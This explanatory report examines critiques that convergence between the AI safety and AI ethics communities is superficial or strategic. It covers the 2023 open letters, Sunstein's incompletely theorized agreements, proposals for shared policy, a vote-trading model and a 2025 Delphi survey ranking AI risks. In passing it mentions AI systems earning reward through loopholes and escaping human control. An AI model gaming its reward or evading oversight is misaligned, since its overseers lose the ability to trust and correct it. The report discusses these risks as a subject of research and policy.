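# Critiques that agreement on AI risk between research communities is superficial or strategic

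## Two research communities and the four charges against their agreement

AI safety and AI ethics are two loosely bounded communities of researchers and advocates concerned with the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI safety studies how advanced AI could cause accidents, serve malicious users or escape human control. This includes catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. AI ethics studies bias, injustice, labour, surveillance and accountability in systems already in use. It deals mainly with present harms, the injuries that deployed AI is already causing to identifiable people or groups. The two communities quarrelled in public in 2023, but members of both have since endorsed some of the same risks, statements and policies. This report uses "convergence" to mean only these shared endorsements. Critics on both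 sides argue that the convergence is superficial, because the parties mean different things, or strategic, because they agree only while it benefits them.

### The two communities

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, sees the two communities as differing mostly in emphasis. Häggström recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were near-synonyms until 2022, when Aaronson went to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other".

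Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the philosophical roots of the safety agenda to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than people could destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning reward through a loophole and how people can supervise work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, has shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics draws instead on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to examine the institution whose past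 decisions the tool learned to repeat.

Ethics papers have two recognised conferences, one on AI, Ethics, and Society and the other on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Both date from 2018, and together they had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself, so to assemble a comparable set of 1,780 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. Much of the field's argument happens outside papers. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that also makes and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*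 (2026) highlights that study's finding of a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes written rules of verification as a remedy. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, building a separate intellectual world freed these researchers from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

The communities also weigh evidence differently. AI ethics relies largely on tangible harms and audits of deployed systems. AI safety tries to anticipate harms, and its case for catastrophic risk rests on forecasts, experiments with existing models, and theoretical argument. Häggström defends the theoretical argument but grants that it is not "written in stone the way a mathematical theorem is". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records a standing complaint in AI ethics that safety researchers attach probabilities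 to catastrophe without evidence. A safety researcher can answer that direct evidence of extinction would come too late to prevent it.

Membership in the two communities is loosely defined, as are their names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. Many researchers in the field would probably agree that it covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI. That definition includes research on bias and privacy, yet the same researchers often treat such research as marginal or as somebody else's subject. The label "ethics" doesn't clearly separate the communities either, since effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, as Bristow and colleagues point out. Individuals also combine views associated with different communities. Someone may take rogue AI seriously and still think that AI companies hold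 too much power, and some researchers, including Häggström, have worked in both fields. However, over 80 percent of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller counted stayed within one field.

### The letters of 2023

The quarrel reached the newspapers through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It eventually received more than 31,000 signatures. The letter raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity, but it also asked for measures an ethics researcher could have proposed, such as independent audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. Its alphabetical list of supporting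 research began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from the fairness conference on the risks of ever larger language models.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, which the open letter calling for an AI pause cited, but they did not support the letter. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause* quotes their call for attention to the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. According to the summary above *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru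 founded, they wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports two other exchanges relevant to what came later. Mitchell said the letter advanced priorities and a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserve to be taken seriously, and that citing researchers implies only that they endorse the sentence citing them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom the letter also cited, fitted neither camp. She objected to the letter even though she had argued in her research that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, without human-level intelligence.

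In mid-May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had begun to speak publicly about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged readers in *No need to wait for the future* to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. Two weeks later, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories above 350. The press release added that it was crucial to address the harms people already suffer, but the statement itself does not mention them.

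### What now passes for convergence

Häggström regards the two communities as natural allies against accelerationists, who fear that caution and regulation will hold AI back. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, goes further and attributes every major harm from AI to concentrated power. People who hold these views can point to real overlaps between the two communities.

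The obvious candidate for a shared list of risks is the seven categories that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in both literatures: opaque models, misspecified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, shifts between training data and real conditions, and malicious use. The two scholars derived this list by sorting papers, and nobody signed it. They also note that the fields often handle a shared item differently. On training data, for example, ethics papers cover accountability, copyright and abusive content, while safety papers cover what the data enable a model to do or to memorise.

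A shared ranking is harder to find in the record of 2023. The extinction statement comes closest. It places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as a "historic coalition" that included ethicists and legal scholars. But the statement does not rank bias, surveillance or labour, so a signatory could privately put them above extinction or far below it.

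The clearest early declaration was a joint letter published in October 2023 by the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. It asked for three US policies to address, in the words of its title, "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". Broader declarations followed in 2025 and 2026.

### The four charges

The definitions charge is the claim that shared risk labels conceal incompatible meanings. Most political words are vague, so the charge is serious only if a policy can satisfy one side's meaning while violating the other's. In Roytburg and Miller's account, AI safety researchers treat "alignment", the usual word for fitting AI to human values, as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If a ministry wants to turn poor applicants away and buys a screening system that does so, the system is aligned in the first sense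 but not the second. In the glossary of Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, and ethics researchers extend it to whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Critics in AI ethics press the charge when others reserve the word "safety" for extinction, arguing that biased policing is also a safety matter for the people stopped. Much of the documentation of these differences, though, comes from writers who want the communities to work together.

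According to the legitimacy charge, allies join mainly to borrow each other's standing. Most of these accusations come from the ethics side, whose main example is the pause letter, which gained scholarly weight from a paper by well-known critics of the industry who rejected its campaign. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how such borrowing can last under what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which groups share venues or documents while each keeps its own agenda and avoids the disagreement. Either group can then use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its methods, priorities or commitments. Safety advocates have a related complaint, aimed chiefly at outsiders. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* warns of low-effort, performative nods to safety, and its author doubts that gradual coalition-building will be enough to counter them. The natural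 defence is still Tegmark's answer to Reuters, that people may cite or join one another on a single point without pretending to agree on the rest.

Both camps make the priority charge, each fearing that a joint agenda will sacrifice its own concerns to the other's. Ethics researchers fear that present harms will always come second. A danger to everyone who will ever live can outweigh any number of wrongful arrests, so an agenda that includes both will keep postponing work on the arrests, a pattern that Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". This is closely related to the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Safety researchers fear that a joint agenda will dilute their work. Some of them argue that if uncontrollable AI is coming, working only on algorithmic bias resembles rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*,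 an image that Bristow and colleagues record among the safety side's grievances. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to step back, but such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

The competition charge concerns whether the agreement is stable. Even sincere allies with clear definitions may fall out if they depend on the same funders, journalists and legislators. Häggström contrasts two models of this problem. In the first, the total attention available to the two fields is fixed, so any attention AI safety gains is lost to AI ethics. In the second, publicity for one field can increase the total, and ethics gains whenever one more unit of attention to safety raises the total by more than one unit. Ethics researchers have mostly argued as if the total were fixed and safety were using it up. Some safety advocates dispute that any such imbalance exists. The theory doesn't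 determine which model is correct, and money and attention may follow different models.

### Superficial and strategic

Critics tend to conflate "superficial" and "strategic", although the first describes the content of an agreement and the second describes the motive for it.

An agreement can be superficial without being strategic. Two researchers may sincerely sign a call for aligned AI when one means control and the other means justice, without gaining anything from it or noticing the difference. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between concepts and conceptions. A concept, such as justice, is general enough for nearly everyone to accept, while a conception is one detailed reading of it. The two researchers share the concept of aligned AI but hold rival conceptions of it.

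Agreement can also be strategic without being superficial. Critics say that company heads profit from talk of extinction because it makes their products look powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and invites regulation that burdens smaller competitors. An executive who signed the 2023 statement for these reasons may still mean by "extinction" exactly what Hinton means. An example closer to the two communities is watermarking, which the pause letter and "Stochastic Parrots" both recommended. They would still have recommended the same measure even if the letter's drafters had included it only to win over ethics researchers.

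The definitions charge is therefore that the agreement is superficial, and the legitimacy charge is that it is strategic. The priority and competition charges could hold even if it were neither, since honest allies who understand each other perfectly can still neglect one partner's concerns or fight over a grant. Shallow agreement is also not always defective. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on what to do, disagree about why, and deliberately leave the reasons unsettled.

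### Three tests

Motives are hard to observe, and each side has reasons to describe the other's unkindly. Three questions about conduct are easier to answer.

One test of the definitions charge is whether both communities apply the shared label to the same cases. If the charge is correct, people from the two communities who each listed ten examples of an AI safety failure would produce lists with little overlap. Watermarking passes this test because both sides had synthetic media in mind. "Safety" does badly on it as long as researchers endorse a definition that covers bias and then treat work on bias as outside the field.

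Signing a document that includes both communities' demands requires neither to give anything up, so it gives little evidence about the priority or competition charges. Policies on which the communities disagree are a better test. For example, a licensing rule that let only approved companies train the most powerful models could reduce the risk of losing control of them. It could also entrench those companies, and AI ethics exists partly to oppose concentrated corporate power. If the alliance held together while a legislature considered such a rule, that would be stronger evidence of agreement than any list of signatures.

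One test of the agreement is whether either side has given anything up for it. Citing a paper or mentioning present harms in a press release requires no sacrifice, and concessions are rarer. Häggström makes a small one. He still accepts the argument from the interests of far-future generations, but he is less enthusiastic about using it in public, partly because dropping it might help persuade ethics researchers. Some ethics researchers have asked safety advocates for another concession, which is to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Concessions can also be strategic, so this test can show how much the people who made the agreement value it but cannot prove that they are sincere.

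## Theoretical arguments: agreeing on action without agreeing on reasons

The main theoretical defence of shallow agreement between the two communities comes from law. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" to explain how judges who disagree about morality can still decide cases together. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later applied the idea to AI policy. Critics can accept that such agreements work in court and still doubt that they will sustain an alliance between researchers.

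### Sunstein's account

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that judges usually agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without addressing deeper theory. Legislators and citizens often do the same. Two people can support a law protecting endangered species without agreeing on why it matters. One may believe that people have duties to nature, while the other hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

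Sunstein's most detailed example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by severity, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that best deterred crime, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to crime prevention. The commission gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

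Incompletely theorized agreements can be more or less specific. People may accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. They may also share a mid-level rule, such as that government may restrict speech only if it poses a clear and present danger, but disagree about both the theory behind it and the speeches it covers. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) is most interested in agreement on particular outcomes and the low-level rules that account for them. He writes that when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

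This matters for the definitions charge because a declaration that AI should be "safe" is an agreement on an abstraction. Legislatures make similar agreements when they tell an agency that its regulations must be "reasonable", and people who took no part in the bargain then decide what the word means. A rule that companies must watermark synthetic images leaves much less room for interpretation. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, does consider abstract agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. But constitutions usually come with courts that can decide what such phrases mean, which open letters lack.

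Sunstein thinks shallow agreement also makes defeat easier to accept. The losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not rejected their whole theory and they may win next time. Shallow agreement also leaves room to change course as facts change, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, and the rule would still be unjust and inefficient.

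Much of this defence depends on the position of judges, who have little time, must reach a decision and lack a democratic mandate to impose grand theories. Sunstein sees no taboo on grand theory in democratic politics, and says it played a role in the women's and environmental movements. Researchers who campaign for AI laws are more like those movements than like a court, so the case for keeping quiet about their reasons is weaker.

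### Earlier attempts to connect the communities

Writers on AI looked for common ground before they borrowed Sunstein's term. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, urged "presentists" and "futurists" to stop debating each other and pursue projects that would benefit both. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present issues because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. People working on present issues could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. An ethics researcher might accept that help and still notice that the argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about biased systems only as preparation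 for something else, which is close to the priority charge.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. "Near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate matters:

- capabilities: whether research concerns current AI or much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead;
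- certainty: whether it concerns well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a spectrum, and a project can fall at a different point on each. Research on whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent, for example, is about both current capabilities and long-term impacts, so neither label fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who placed most of their own work in this area, worried that researchers would neglect such questions.

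The labels can also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged Nick Bostrom's case for taking the danger of superhuman AI seriously by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was at that time. Other disputes involve values, such as whether people alive today, or the worst-off among them, have a special claim to help. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to state such assumptions openly and to learn what motivates colleagues with other priorities.

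### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, gave more or less the opposite advice for policy work, proposing that the communities bypass a theoretical disagreement when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. The two pieces of advice are compatible if researchers argue about assumptions at conferences and set those arguments aside when drafting a law, though the same few people may have to do both.

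Some of the disagreements Stix and Maas reviewed are familiar ones about evidence. For example, some researchers treat the failures of existing systems as small-scale demonstrations of how hard it will be to align advanced AI, while others think that extrapolation is unwarranted. Stix and Maas concede that differences over how much uncertainty is acceptable may be hard to resolve. They mention disagreements about values but say little about them, which leaves a gap in their argument that the communities' differences are manageable.

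Stix and Maas give most weight to two practical disagreements. The first is whether today's harms will have lasting consequences. A safety researcher who thinks they won't may discount work on those harms. Stix and Maas answer that surveillance, automation and military AI will probably become more disruptive as systems improve, and that present harms affect how vulnerable society will be to later ones. The second is whether policy written now can still matter once the technology and the political setting have changed. They doubt that many scholars really hold the pessimistic view that it can't, and they expect current research to stay useful for longer than pessimists assume.

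Stix and Maas support their case for a united front with examples from other technologies. They suggest that a public feud between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced nanotechnology researchers to a caricature and cost them political influence. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Stix and Maas also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists and lawyers set shared standards for recombinant DNA. These cases make it plausible that unity helps, but three selected examples cannot show how often it does, or how often it produces bad policy.

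Stix and Maas propose four areas for shared policy. The first is norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. People with near-term concerns may fear abuse of vulnerable people, while those with long-term concerns may fear the eventual open development of dangerous systems, but both can ask researchers to take more care. The second is military AI, where activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together for years. The third is measures against AI-enabled disinformation, since both groups need a public that can make informed decisions. The fourth is limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and do. Critics of surveillance have an immediate reason to support such limits, and people concerned with the distant future may fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

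None of these areas requires either community to support something it plainly dislikes, so they are sensible places to start but weak tests of the alliance.

Stix and Maas acknowledge limits to their proposal. An agreement that skips the reasons can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where it will stop applying. It is also a stopgap, and if the communities rush into supporting policy X, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Stix and Maas also recognize that they assume AI issues are urgent and the underlying debates intractable, and that others could reject both assumptions.

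Stix and Maas worry most about vagueness. A certification scheme that names its safety tests is an agreement on a policy, but a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" may only look like one and commit nobody to anything. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because the parties stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return. This is a friendlier version of the criticism about definitions, made by two of the main advocates of agreeing on action without agreeing on reasons. It also provides a way to judge any joint statement, by asking whether a regulator could act on it without first choosing between the signatories' meanings.

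### The argument from a common opponent

Gideon Futerman made a stronger claim in *We are fighting a shared battle*, the forum essay of March 2023 that traced the harms of AI to concentrated power. Stix and Maas wanted cooperation on selected policies, whereas Futerman argued that the communities face the same opponents, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, and need the same remedies. On this view, it matters little for politics whether language models are "stochastic parrots" or close to superintelligence. If they are parrots, companies use the promise of superintelligence to excuse the harm that unreliable systems do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, he argued, campaigners should slow the companies' research, reduce the hype and bring in public scrutiny through competition law, liability for harmful outputs, controls on computing power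 and similar measures.

Futerman supplies a shared reason, the danger of unaccountable corporate power, so the agreement is no longer purely shallow. The allies can use this reason to guide them in cases they did not foresee. But the alliance now depends on a diagnosis that can be disputed.

In the comments under the essay, David Mathers disputed the claim that the size of the danger is irrelevant. He argued that if superintelligence is not a serious threat, the expected harm from AI is much smaller and the benefits of commercial development might outweigh it. He gave the example of wind farms, which harm wildlife but are not bad overall. Futerman replied that even a limited system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons, and that the essay addressed people who already considered the risks too high. Mathers responded that the nuclear example was a reason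 for a targeted rule about nuclear command, not for a general effort to block AI.

Mathers's argument is the more convincing one when the proposed remedy is drastic. A halt to research has large downsides, so its supporters need an estimate of the harm it would prevent. The objection is weaker against making companies pay for damage they cause, because liability grows with the damage.

Another commenter, keller_scholl, questioned whether companies are the right target. Governments in the United States and China treat AI as a national interest, and the commenter thought it would be unprecedented to persuade two rival superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology. Futerman cited the regulation of bioweapons as a possible precedent and noted that private companies, not armies, were developing the large models. If states took over development, a coalition built to restrain companies would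 have to find a new opponent and probably new remedies.

Another objection in the discussion was that coalitions dilute their members' goals and discourage frank speech, since people may keep quiet about views their allies would find strange. For instance, both communities might agree that testing AI systems is important but disagree strongly about which tests to run. Futerman's answer was to run both sets, which works with enough testers and money, but a regulator with a small budget would still have to choose.

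### When a new case divides the reasons

Critics reply that agreement without shared reasons works for a single decision but gives no guidance afterwards. Suppose both communities support a rule that laboratories must review research for possible misuse before publishing it. Ethics researchers want to protect people from harassment and fraud, and safety researchers want to establish habits of caution before systems become more dangerous. A laboratory then cites the rule as grounds for keeping secret a new model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Safety researchers may approve, while ethics researchers may object because outsiders need the data and the weights to check the model for bias. Each group's position is consistent with its reasons for supporting the rule, and the rule doesn't settle which group is right.

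Sunstein partly answers this in his account of legal analogy. He argues that judges need some principle to carry a decision from one case to another, but that a low-level principle is enough. The allies could agree that a laboratory may withhold only material that a reviewer connects to a specific misuse, and that approved auditors must have access to the rest. They could apply this principle without a theory of future generations or of social justice, but they would still have to negotiate it, preferably before the laboratory made its request.

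Courts also have advantages that an alliance lacks. Judges must decide the cases before them, precedents constrain them, and a judge who is outvoted stays on the same court. A research community can leave an alliance after losing an argument with its allies, and it may have a reason to leave even when it is winning.

### A vote-trading example

Sunstein mentions strategic behaviour and bargaining among officials but leaves them for others to analyse. They matter because parties can, for example, trade votes, each supporting a measure it dislikes in return for one it wants.

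Suppose safety advocates value the licensing of frontier models, the most powerful ones, at 10 and mandatory bias audits at −2, perhaps because audits would take up regulators' time. Ethics advocates value audits at 10 and licensing at −2, perhaps because licences could protect large companies from competition. Neither group has enough support to pass its measure alone, but together they can pass both.

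| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither measure passes | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing alone | 10 | −2 |
| Bias audits alone | −2 | 10 |
| Both measures | 8 | 8 |

The package gives each group 8, so both prefer it to nothing. Suppose a legislator with other votes to offer proposes a separate deal for licensing alone. A would get 10 instead of 8, while B would get −2, which is worse than no law. B would have the same incentive to accept a separate deal on audits. Preemption could leave B even worse off, because a national licensing law that overrode state rules on bias would also remove protections B already had.

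Whether A leaves depends on how likely the separate deal is to succeed. Let *v* be the value of A's own measure, *c* the cost to A of its partner's measure, and *p* the probability that the separate deal passes once A has left. Assume that the package is certain to pass if A stays, and that A gets nothing if the separate deal fails. Staying is worth *v* − *c*, and leaving is worth *pv* on average. A therefore does at least as well by staying when:

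*v* − *c* ≥ *pv*, or *p* ≤ 1 − *c*/*v*

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, so A should stay unless the separate deal has more than an 80 percent chance of success. If the package has a 50 percent chance of passing, staying is worth 4 and the threshold falls to 0.4. An alliance is therefore easier to break up when it looks unlikely to win.

Legislative rules can protect the package. If both measures are in one bill that nobody can split, A has no separate deal to accept. If licensing comes to a vote first, B has to trust A to support audits afterwards.

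Future dealings can also protect the agreement. When the separate deal is certain to pass, A stays only if it would lose at least 2 in some other way by leaving, such as through lost reputation or lost help. Suppose the groups face a similar pair of measures every year, and B would never cooperate again after a betrayal. A then compares 8 every year with 10 once and nothing afterwards. If A values a benefit next year at a fraction *d* of the same benefit now, staying is worth 8/(1 − *d*). This is at least 10 whenever *d* is at least 0.2, so even a fairly impatient group would stay. But this works only if A will need B again. If legislators can offer A a separate deal every year, A gets 10 every year without B, so valuing future benefits no longer gives it a reason to stay.

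The package needs no such protection if each group values the other's measure at zero or more. If A came to value bias audits at 1, the package would be worth 11 to A and licensing alone would still be worth 10. Stix and Maas's four policy areas are attempts to find cases like this. Persuasion is therefore useful even to people who care only about results, because an ally who wants the whole package is less likely to accept a deal that includes only its own measure.

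A strategic alliance can still be useful if neither group changes its mind. Both groups get 8 instead of nothing, and they can be honest about the trade. A can say publicly that it doubts the value of bias audits but supports them in return for B's support on licensing. A would be dishonest only if it pretended to want the audits for their own sake, or had already decided to abandon them. This openness distinguishes the trade from compartmentalized coexistence, where the partners avoid their disagreement. It could also be a step towards critical bridging, where they state the disagreement and work on problems they share. The legitimacy charge is weaker against an open trade, because a partner that knows the terms can decide whether the deal justifies lending its name. This does not show that the package is good for everyone else, whose gains and losses are not in the table.

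### More than two camps

The example treats each community as one actor with one set of preferences. Bristow and colleagues object that people hold many different views on AI and that the two familiar camps are partly stereotypes. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, how far anyone can steer the technology, and how much control individuals should have over AI systems. Other groups also have a stake in the outcome, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in the majority world, the countries where most of humanity lives. People within each group also differ in politics and culture.

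AlgorithmWatch, which published *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), concentrates on present and near-future problems, which would seem to place it in AI ethics. It also takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with broad human-level abilities) as the sole focus of debate. If AlgorithmWatch had signed a joint declaration with a safety group, a journalist might have reported that two camps were converging, even though AlgorithmWatch need not have changed its position to sign.

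Pluralism also complicates the vote-trading example. Group A's average value of −2 for bias audits could come from some members who value them at 3 and others who value them at −7. Leaders who promised A's support might be unable to deliver it, while the members at 3 would support the audits without a trade. Bristow and colleagues see an advantage in such mixed loyalties. When people do not divide neatly into opposing groups, there are more "surprising validators", who can vouch for an idea from the other side, and any majority is more likely to include members of each minority.

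The two camps do differ, however. Bristow and colleagues identify real differences, above all in how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. They also contrast the broadly utilitarian values of safety research, which count the interests of future generations, with the priority that ethics research gives to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The collaboration figures from Roytburg and Miller also suggest two clusters with relatively few links between them. Such clusters can persist even when many people fall somewhere in the middle, and those people are probably the easiest to recruit for a joint statement. A statement could therefore collect many signatures without anyone at either end having changed their mind.

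## Expert surveys: what a shared ranking measures

A joint statement carries its signatories' names, so people may sign it to win or please an ally. An anonymous survey removes most of that incentive. If safety and ethics researchers gave the same risks the highest ratings in such a survey, critics would find it harder to call the agreement strategic. The agreement could still be superficial, because respondents may interpret the same description of a risk differently.

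### How experts produce a ranking

In a one-off survey, each expert answers once without seeing anyone else's answers, and the organisers rank the risks by average rating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that in such surveys the wording of a question can change the answer, the people who reply may be unrepresentative, and a number that people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. Changes between surveys are also hard to interpret. The median date that researchers gave for artificial general intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether they had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years away.

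A Delphi study surveys experts over two or more rounds. They rate the risks anonymously, see how the group answered and why, and may then revise their ratings. The researchers build the ranking from the final answers. Anonymity should stop famous participants from dominating, and the written reasons give experts a chance to notice that they have misread a definition. In principle, this makes a Delphi study better suited than a one-off survey to finding out whether experts mean the same thing.

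### The Delphi study of 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent ranking. It reports three survey rounds, held between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. The list includes discrimination, toxic content and environmental harm as well as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, so both communities could find their concerns in it.

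For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who put 50 points on "substantial" (3) and 50 on "severe" (4) would give the risk an expected severity of 3.5. These five risks came out on top in the scenario where governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks:

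| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The experts saw a definition of each risk. "Competitive dynamics" meant a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" covered both the concentration of power among the owners of advanced AI and the unfair distribution of its benefits. "False information" meant errors that AI spreads inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation was listed separately.

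Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order is weak evidence of convergence, even though a standard worry of AI safety comes first and two familiar subjects of AI ethics are close behind. Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90 percent fell within one point of the median and a majority fell exactly on it. They applied this rule only to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They considered such a rule inappropriate for severity, where each expert had given a whole distribution. They report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

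The experts agreed much less on another question in the same study, in which they all saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, about half the share of the top concern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

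The study doesn't report severity ratings by discipline or community, which is a serious gap for this question. If half a panel rated bias at 5 and the other half rated it at 1, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Saeri and colleagues did record participants' employers and areas of expertise, and published their data. Someone could use it to compare the ratings of people who claim expertise in discrimination with those of people who claim it in misalignment, although many participants may belong to both groups.

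### How a survey can create agreement

Broad categories make agreement easier. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covered both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with off-the-shelf software. "Dangerous capabilities" covered harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, and a system that helped someone make a bioweapon could fit either category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such groupings may hide important distinctions. They kept the categories broad because a longer list would have overburdened participants, who already had to rate each risk in several ways.

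Feedback between rounds can also pull people towards the middle. An expert who sees that most colleagues chose a higher number may raise their own because they learned something from the colleagues' reasons, or just to avoid standing out. In the written comments, one participant reported raising the scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that corner-cutting could lead to severe harm, while another stood by earlier estimates for overreliance. The survey also filled in people's previous answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. To measure the group's influence, researchers would need a control group that rated the same risks three times without feedback.

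Recruitment is a third source of agreement. Saeri and colleagues recruited from conference attendees, authors, referrals and their professional networks, let experts nominate themselves, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. People tend to suggest colleagues who read the same papers. Of the 826 experts the team invited directly or through such suggestions, 163 completed the survey. Experts who answer questions about AI risk may also be more worried about it than those who don't.

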